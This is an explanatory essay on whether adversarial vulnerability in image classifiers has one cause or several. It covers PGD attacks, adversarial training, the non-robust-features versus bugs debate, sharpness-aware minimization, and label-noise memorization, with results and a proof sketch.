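# Is adversarial vulnerability one phenomenon or several?

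## What adversarial examples are and how they have been explained

Image classifiers are machine-learning models that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The good ones rival people on standard tests, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make them misclassify it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda that the neural network GoogLeNet classified correctly. They moved its colour values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The result looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. Later reviews, such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprint the pair of pictures.

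An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model commit an error that a competent person would not. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), but the practice is older. In 2004, researchers were fooling spam filters by altering the text of e-mails. The 2013 results surprised people because an attacker had to change so little, and because the choice of change mattered so much. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51 percent right. When they instead computed a change to fool the classifier, one about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

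### Measuring a change and searching for one

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Work on adversarial examples mostly uses three, which *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising every number by 0.03 is a change of size 0.03 in L-infinity and about 1.7 in L2, while raising a single number from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1 in both.

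The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The inputs within the budget form a ball around the original. The budget stands in, sometimes poorly, for the condition researchers care about, that a person would still give the same answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Some attacks don't fit this scheme, so *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) gives a second, broader definition that includes visible patches stuck onto an image and images that an attacker generates from scratch.

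Within the ball, the attacker faces an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its true label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

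Szegedy and colleagues had posed the slightly different problem of finding the smallest $\delta$ that makes the model output a particular wrong label. This measures the distance to the nearest error of that kind. Most later work on defences uses the fixed-budget version, which tests whether there is any error within a given distance.

How well an attacker can solve the problem depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A transfer attack doesn't require this access, because the attacker builds the adversarial example against another model, often one trained on similar data, and then submits it to the target. Surprisingly, this can work even between networks whose training sets have no images in common, as Szegedy and colleagues observed in early work on adversarial examples.

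Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in a single step. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then moved every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. A single step is fast, but it treats the loss as linear across the whole ball. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the error rate under this attack on ImageNet photographs stayed between 63 and 69 percent even as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

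Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many small steps:

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull the image back inside the ball. Under L-infinity this just means clipping any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
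5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pull back into the ball, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, because the loss surface has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but conceded that there might be isolated, higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

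Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack must be stated because a weak one makes the model look more robust than it is. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, scored 56.1 percent against the one-step attack, 50.0 percent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent against twenty, all with a budget of 8 out of 255. It scored 64.2 percent against seven-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy.

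That network was the product of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the network in its current state, keeps the original labels, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the update has changed the network. Formally, the procedure nests the attacker's problem inside the usual training problem:

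$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried one-step adversarial training in 2014. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces and gains no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD itself made networks more robust, but it lowered their CIFAR-10 architecture's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 percent with ordinary training to 87.3 percent.

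### The proposed explanations

Szegedy and colleagues presented the first adversarial examples and tentatively offered the first explanation for them. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of input space that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They linked these pockets to the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

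In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, and an attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then increases by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.03, the output increases by about 9, although no single input has changed much. Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly around each input because they are easier to train.

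Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the tilt of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a model's answer switches from one class to another. Real images fill only a thin sheet of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well on the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet, so a small change that moves an image off the sheet can push it across the boundary. Tilting the boundary in a direction in which the data hardly vary has very little effect on accuracy. In a worked example where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, they tilt the boundary from 10 to 90 percent of a right angle, and only 0.2 percent of the data change class.

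The high-dimensional account is that adversarial examples arise from the geometry of the space the data occupy. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies the artificial task of deciding which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It proves that if a model misclassifies a fixed small share of the points on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ or faster as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. This holds for any model, wherever its errors lie, because in high dimensions most of a sphere lies close to any region that covers even a small fixed share of it.

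Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued, also in 2018, that models see too few examples. Learning to classify correctly throughout a ball around each input can take far more data than learning to classify the inputs themselves. As the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes their work, the standard datasets are too small to train robust classifiers.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the vulnerability to patterns that do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number. For a two-class task with labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label by perturbing $x$ within the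 budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these features along with the ones people would recognise, and an attacker can then flip them. Below, "feature-based" adversarial examples are those that work by adding or removing predictive patterns of the data.

Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year by constructing adversarial examples that use no such pattern. These examples, called adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in a particular trained model, and a second model trained on them learns nothing that helps with real images.

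Another proposed cause is memorized label noise, which Amartya Sanyal and colleagues argued for in 2020. Large datasets contain some wrong labels, and big networks often train until they fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones, which is known as interpolation. To fit a cat image labelled "dog", a network must answer "dog" in a small region of input space around that image. A small change to a correctly labelled cat image nearby can then cause an error.

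Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed superposition as another explanation in 2022. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, and it must then store them along overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can exploit this overlap by making small changes to many features unrelated to the target class, each of which slightly activates a feature that is related to it.

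### Three meanings of "one phenomenon"

Some of these accounts contradict each other, such as those that blame too much nonlinearity and those that blame too little, but many do not. Gilmer and colleagues say their geometric results are consistent with Schmidt's result about data. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper suggests that they have found the only cause, but in a footnote they allow for others and cite Nakkiran's bugs as an example. They claim only that vulnerability will persist as long as useful non-robust features exist and nothing discourages models from using them, whatever else contributes to it.

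The claim that adversarial vulnerability is one phenomenon can mean three things. It can mean that a single mechanism produces all adversarial examples. It can mean that all adversarial examples share a measurable trait, such as a tendency to transfer between models. Or it can mean that a single change to the training or the data would protect against all of them. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

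Adversarial training has been explained in more than one way. Ilyas and colleagues read it as a way of keeping a network from relying on non-robust features. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), which builds on the work of Tanay and Griffin, conjectures that it removes the tilt of the decision boundary along directions in which the data vary little. If both readings are right, adversarial training helps both a network that relies on fragile but real patterns and a network with a tilted boundary, so we cannot tell from the improvement which fault a network had. This is unsurprising, because the min-max formula above contains a ball, a label and a loss, but no term for the mechanism. Training reduces high loss anywhere in the ball, whatever caused it.

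Adversarial examples that look alike can have different causes. Tanay and Griffin distinguished two types in linear classifiers. The first affects even the most accurate boundary and cannot be removed without giving up some accuracy. The second appears only when overfitting has tilted the boundary further than accuracy requires, and it can be removed by regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its data. Both types can involve very small perturbations, so size alone does not distinguish them.

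Surveys from 2017 to 2021 did not settle on an explanation. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) called it an open question why adversarial examples exist, and wrote that no paper had yet explained how those in different applications, from face recognition to malware detection, relate to one another. A year later, Serban and colleagues judged that linearity was not a full explanation but clearly contributed, since some very effective attacks depend on it. They left open how large the adversarial regions are. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* lists six hypotheses and concludes that none is universally accepted, because proofs are lacking. In 2021, Akhtar and colleagues still reported a wide impression that the phenomenon was "not fully understood", and their list of hypotheses also included limits on computation and the inherent uncertainty of a network's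 predictions. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote that they knew of no approach that united all these observations, and proposed one based on how a network's errors can shrink at every point but at different rates.

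## Attacks that use real data patterns and attacks that use quirks of one model

Feature-based adversarial examples and adversarial bugs are hard to tell apart by eye, because both change the model's answer while barely changing the image. The main test is to train a second network on the perturbed images and see whether it learns anything that helps it classify ordinary images.

### Useful and robustly useful features

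To compare how useful different features are, Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful if its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, is at least $\rho$, for some $\rho > 0$. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after the attacker has made the most damaging change the budget allows:

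$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with $\gamma$ set to zero.

The second quantity has a simple form when the feature is linear, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that it equals

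$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \varepsilon s,$$

where $s$ is large if the weights are large but the weighted sum varies little across real images. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.5 and $s = 2$. With a budget of 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 survives the attack. With a budget of 0.3, the correlation becomes −0.1, so the feature now points to the wrong class. The same feature is robust at one budget and non-robust at another.

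### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary adversarial perturbations contain useful features. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the training images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class one place along the list (cat to deer, dog to frog).
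3. Run 100 steps of PGD within an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the image to the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it classified 63.3 percent of the test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7 percent when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would score 10 percent, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3 percent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9 percent for random targets and 64.4 percent for fixed ones.

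The fixed rule is the harder test because it labels every picture that looks like a dog as a frog. A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore call the test dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network gave that shifted answer for only 16.2 percent of test images, so it had relied more on the faint perturbations than on the shapes.

Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 3. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so they should carry little information about the target class. The new network was right on 5.8 percent of test images and gave the shifted answer on 65.5 percent. So what the network in the earlier experiment learned about real images came from the perturbations that fool an ordinary network, not from the relabelling procedure.

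Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured a flaw in the random-target result. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 toward each new label, which restores a weak correlation. A new network could learn the robust feature from these shifts alone. This can't happen under the fixed rule, because the feature still strongly indicates the old class and a shift of 0.1 doesn't reverse that.

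Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features from a robust model, using linear features so that their robustness could be calculated. The classifier scored 23.5 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target data and 6.81 percent, below chance, when trained on the fixed-target data. Ilyas and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 score of 63.3 percent, but Goh compares the 23.5 percent with 88 percent, which matches their score for the ImageNet subset. The leak may therefore account for a larger part of the result than Goh's comparison implies. The 23.5 percent is also a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the point and say that they designed the fixed-target rule partly to guard against it.

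Eric Wallace raised a different worry, that the second network may be copying the first, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the second network has a different architecture. It could be copying features, but they say this is their hypothesis. If the first network's perturbations exploited directions that are useless on real images, copying those directions wouldn't help the second network on real images. This seems right to me for the fixed-target result, but it doesn't settle how much of each perturbation is useful.

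Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. Networks trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. They scored 59.24 percent on the tissue slides, where chance is 11 percent, and 81.62 percent on the pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50 percent. Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so Goh's leak may have inflated these scores. A second comparison does not depend on relabelling. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, cut accuracy on unaltered tissue slides from 88.55 to 76.08 percent, but raised it from 24.89 to 45.78 percent on slides with blur, noise and similar corruptions.

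### An attack built to avoid shared patterns

The relabelling experiment shows that PGD perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that a perturbation needs them to fool a network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to build perturbations without these patterns.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to call a dog a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the gradient toward "plane" will probably make the picture a little bluer, and blueness is a real clue. Nakkiran's attack cancels such clues with the help of other networks. Let $f$ be the target network, $y$ the true class and $t$ the wrong class the attacker wants. The attacker also trains an ensemble of networks $f_i$ on the same task, from different random starting weights, and looks for a perturbed image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

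$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right].$$

The first term is the usual one and pulls $f$ toward the wrong class. The second is small only if the other networks still give the right answer. Making the picture bluer would push all the networks toward "plane", so the second term penalises that change and leaves one that affects $f$ alone.

Nakkiran modified the PGD attack to use ten other networks when attacking a ResNet18, then tested the resulting images on a newly trained network not used in the attack. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled the target 99.6 percent of the time, and 52.1 percent of its examples transferred, meaning the new network predicted the same wrong class. The modified attack fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time, and 0.8 percent of its examples transferred. Under an L2 budget, the modification reduced transfer from 82.5 to 1.7 percent.

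Nakkiran then ran the fixed-rule relabelling experiment on both sets of L-infinity images. The network trained on ordinary PGD images got 23.7 percent of the clean test set right, and the one trained on the modified images got 2.5 percent. The second network gave the shifted answer 75.9 percent of the time, as expected if it could learn only from the visible shapes.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out bugs and were claiming only that fixing them will not be enough. They accept both Nakkiran's images and a toy task of telling black squares from white ones as real examples of bugs. Transfer and learning both fail in these cases, which they take as further evidence that the two go together.

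Engstrom and colleagues' reply is weaker where it argues that useful patterns can't be a minor by-product of PGD. Their evidence is that 43.7 percent of their second network's answers followed those patterns and 16.2 percent followed the visible shapes. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary L-infinity PGD, 23.7 percent of answers followed the perturbations and 40.4 percent followed the shapes. The 23.7 percent is still well above chance, so the perturbations contained useful patterns, but how strongly they influence a network's answers depends on the attack and the architecture.

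### How often an ordinary attack finds a bug

Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to produce bugs, meaning adversarial examples that use quirks of one model. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often PGD produces them without that term.

Their measure also uses an ensemble. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture, data and training method but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities, before and after the perturbation, and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two averages. This distance is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided by $d_{y,t}$, the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two unaltered images, one from the true class and one from the wrong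 class:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{d_{y,t}}.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged output of the four networks. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as swapping a cat photograph for a dog photograph would. A score near 0 means that the other networks' outputs hardly changed, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug.

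As one check of the measure, they repeated the relabelling experiment with images from Nakkiran's attack, which have low scores by design. With random targets, accuracy on the clean test set was 11.3 percent, compared with 62.0 percent for ordinary PGD images. With fixed targets, it was 7.8 percent, compared with 33.4 percent.

The second check altered adversarial examples with the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes often used in training. Training with these changes pushes a network toward features that survive them, so adversarial examples that use real features should survive them too. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1 percent of the time. Examples from Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9 percent of the time, and in 85.7 percent of cases the network went back to the original image's label.

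Crawford and colleagues then ran ordinary PGD against CIFAR-10 networks at several L-infinity budgets and scored every successful example. In the table, examples that score below 0.10 count as bugs.

| Budget | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: bugs among successes | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: bugs among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
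| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, bugs make up most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. The share depends on the cut-off. With a stricter limit of 0.01, bugs make up 23.1 percent at 1/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the share falls more slowly, from 34.7 percent at 3/255 to 10.3 percent at 8/255 and 1.2 percent at 16/255.

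The adversarially trained network shows the same decline at much larger budgets. At 8/255, bugs make up a far larger share of the successful attacks on it than on the ordinary network, but adversarial training doesn't make bugs worse, because far fewer attacks succeed. If the drop from clean accuracy roughly counts the successes, about 10 in every 100 test images are misclassified because of a bug at 8/255, compared with about 36 in 100 for the ordinary network at only 3/255. Adversarial training therefore protects against both kinds of example, although Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a way of discouraging non-robust features.

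### Removing bugs without changing the features

Crawford and colleagues also found a training method that acts mainly on bugs. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs a network's parameters during training, where adversarial training perturbs the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\nu\| \le r} L(\theta + \nu, x, y)\right].$$

Sharpness-aware minimization favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, and its designers meant it to improve accuracy on ordinary images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that it also gives some robustness to small perturbations, and attributes this to the network implicitly learning more robust features.

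If this were the reason, an attacker would need larger perturbations to manipulate the features of a SAM-trained network. To test this, Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations on the ensemble, so that the perturbations would exploit shared patterns, and recorded the smallest one that fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average L-infinity size was 0.013 (about 3.3/255) for both ordinary training and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarial training. On SVHN, fooling the SAM-trained network took slightly smaller perturbations than fooling the ordinary one.

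The share of bugs did fall. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, it dropped from 64.3 to 27.8 percent, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. On SVHN at 3/255, the share dropped from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and accuracy rose from 47.7 to 64.0 percent. Crawford and colleagues connect this to the shape of the loss around each example. When they plotted the loss for the attacker's label, bugs sat in narrow, steep dips, while feature-based examples sat in broad dips like those around real images.

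The share of examples that count as bugs may also be lower because the four comparison networks were trained with SAM too. If SAM makes networks more alike, more examples will transfer and fewer will count as bugs, even if no blind spot has gone away. The gains in robust accuracy suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because they don't depend on the comparison networks.

However, those gains are small at larger budgets. At 3/255 on CIFAR-10, SAM cut the share of bugs from 39.6 to 16.2 percent, but robust accuracy rose only from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. For most images where PGD would have found a bug, it found a feature-based example instead. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' reply to Nakkiran, which implies that repairing bugs helps little while attacks can still use features.

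### What the budget decides

Raising the budget can't reduce the number of images that have a bug within it, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Nakkiran's results fit this. The modified attack found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255, where Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary PGD almost never returns one. In Nakkiran's words, "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well." The shift in the table from bugs at small budgets to features at large ones therefore reflects which examples PGD finds much more than which ones exist.

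Crawford and colleagues suggest that PGD favours features when the perturbation budget is large enough because it follows the gradient of the loss. Predictive patterns shape the loss during training, so they also strongly influence its gradient. Below about 3/255, the budget is often too small to change those patterns enough, and the attacks that still succeed include many that exploit bugs.

This measure can misclassify attacks. It counts a perturbation as a bug when it fails to affect four similar networks, so an attack on a real but obscure pattern would count as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned that pattern. The five networks also share an architecture and a training set, so they could share a blind spot, and an attack on it would count as feature-based. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot, and they expect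 bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum.

Their checks also tested the ends of that spectrum. The images that a second network failed to learn from came from Nakkiran's attack, not from the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD produced at 1/255. Some of those low-scoring examples could be images that already lay close to the boundary, where a slight change to a real feature was enough to flip one network's prediction but too small to affect the ensemble much. This can't explain all of them, since SAM more than halved the share at the same budget. Still, 64.3 percent is better read as the share of examples that other networks barely respond to than as an exact count of bugs.

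The relabelling experiment, conversely, does not show that most perturbations contain useful patterns, because a second network can learn from a training set in which only some of them do. Crawford and colleagues found that feature-based examples on CIFAR-10 need an average L2 perturbation of 0.38, with a spread of 0.21. The original experiment's budget of 0.5 would therefore have been enough for many images but probably not all.

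### What counts as a feature

The distinction between the two kinds of example depends on what counts as a feature, and the formal definition is not enough to decide that. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, there is a second function that agrees with it on all real data but changes wildly on inputs very close to that data. This second function is useful and non-robust by definition, so every dataset has non-robust features.

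Goh gives a more concrete case, in which a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile, useless one. The mixture can be both useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is not fragile. Goh notes that the fixed-rule experiment rules out this mixture as an explanation. If it were the explanation, the attack would flip only the useless part, the useful part would stay tied to the wrong label, and the second network would fail on real images. In practice, the experiment therefore defines a feature better than the formula does. Under the experiment's definition, a perturbation contains a feature if a new network can learn something from it that holds for clean images.

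That definition depends on how the new network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried networks that learn without labels. They built a dataset from non-robust features by another of Ilyas and colleagues' methods, which slightly alters an image until an ordinary classifier's internal response resembles its response to a different image. They then trained on it in four ways:

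- supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels;
- contrastive learning, in which it learns to give similar internal responses to altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, in which it learns to remove noise.

To compare the results, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. They used the lowest of the four ratios to measure a feature's usefulness across methods. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original supervised test, the two had been almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823.

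The same thing happened in reverse when Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network. A new contrastive network trained on those features reached 60.02 percent accuracy, but a supervised network reached 18.71 percent and a masked-image network 10.09 percent, about chance. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not "real" features.

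These results don't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who defined usefulness as correlation with the label. A pattern can predict labels well and still be of little use for other tasks. A network that learns to fill in missing patches is trained without labels, so its training doesn't especially reward learning a faint pattern that predicts them. Contrastive learning also heavily alters the training images, which may destroy such patterns before the network can learn them.

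The boundary between methods isn't sharp either, because some of the apparent gap between them comes from the details of the attack. Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive network using its own training objective, then tested the images on a classifier built on top of it. Accuracy fell only from 78.51 to 70.31 percent. When they simplified the objective so that the attack only pushed the network's internal response away from the original one, accuracy fell to 33.20 percent. A direct attack on the classifier reduced it to 0.78 percent.

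Non-robust patterns also affect trained networks differently when nobody attacks. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unaltered images of the ImageNet validation set. In one pair of ResNet-50 networks, only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, as expected if non-robust features help, but only the adversarially trained network was right on another 2,140. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust patterns misled the ordinary network on those 2,140 images. When they filtered out the fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8 percent of them correctly.

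Some of that recovery is to be expected, because Zhang and colleagues had selected images that the network always got wrong, so any change could only help. Their other results are better evidence of where the patterns reside. Cropping 2 percent from the edges moved 738 images out of the misled group and 873 new ones in. The misled groups for different architectures usually shared less than 15 percent of their combined images. When they transplanted the fine detail of a misled image onto an image that both networks had classified correctly, the wrong answer carried over in only 0.17 percent of cases. The fine detail is part of the image, but whether it misleads depends on the rest of the image and on the network.

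## Label noise and memorization as a cause

A network that has memorized a wrong label gives wrong answers in a small region around the mislabelled image. Ordinary test images almost never fall inside such a small region, so test accuracy barely drops, but an attacker can push nearby images of the same true class into it.

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. According to this explanation of adversarial examples, the same overfitting becomes harmful when an attacker chooses the inputs.

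### Black images and white images

Nakkiran built a task in which hidden predictive patterns could not explain adversarial vulnerability. Each image has 3,072 numbers, like a CIFAR-10 picture, and starts as all white (every number is 1) or all black (every number is −1). Random noise then shifts each number by up to 0.1, and 10 percent of the images get the wrong label. Because the noise leaves every number at least 0.9 from zero, a classifier that checks the sign of their sum identifies every image correctly, even if an attacker shifts each number by less than 0.9.

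Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 white or black images with added pixel noise, some of them mislabeled, until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 in L-infinity was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one epoch (one pass through the training data) was robust. Nakkiran proposes that the network first learns the correct boundary, and later has to make its output change very steeply to fit the wrong labels. The pixel noise makes this fitting possible, because without it all white images would be identical and no network could classify some as white and others as black.

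However, being close to a mislabelled training image can't explain a flip at 0.01, because practically no test image is within 0.01 of one. In two white images with independent noise, a given pixel value differs by less than 0.01 only about one time in ten, and all 3,072 values must do so for the images to be within 0.01 of each other. The network's wrong answers must therefore extend far beyond the mislabelled images that caused them.

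### How much data the theorem needs

*How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) proved that any classifier that fits noisy labels is vulnerable if the data are concentrated in a limited number of small balls, each containing a single class. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removed those conditions. Its theorem covers any two-class classifier $f$ that fits all $m$ of its training examples, each mislabeled with probability $\eta$.

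Let $\rho$ be the perturbation budget. Choose any closed, bounded region $\mathcal{C}$ of the input space, and let $\mu(\mathcal{C})$ be the share of the data that falls inside it. The covering number $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that together cover $\mathcal{C}$. If

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal{C})\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker can make $f$ err on at least $\mu(\mathcal{C})/4$ of all inputs. Suppose 100 balls cover all the data and a tenth of the labels are wrong. About 66,000 training examples then make it 95 percent certain that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable.

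The proof runs as follows:

1. Take the class that makes up at least half of the data in $\mathcal{C}$, and cover its part of the region with $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of this class's data. The discarded balls hold less than half of the data between them, so the remaining balls hold more than half.
3. A training example from this class lands in a given remaining ball and has the wrong label with probability at least $\eta/(2N)$. With $m$ as large as the theorem requires, it is very likely that every remaining ball contains a mislabelled example.
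4. Two points in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart. Every input in a remaining ball is therefore within the budget of a mislabelled example, where $f$ gives the wrong answer.

These inputs make up at least half of one half of the data in $\mathcal{C}$, which gives the quarter.

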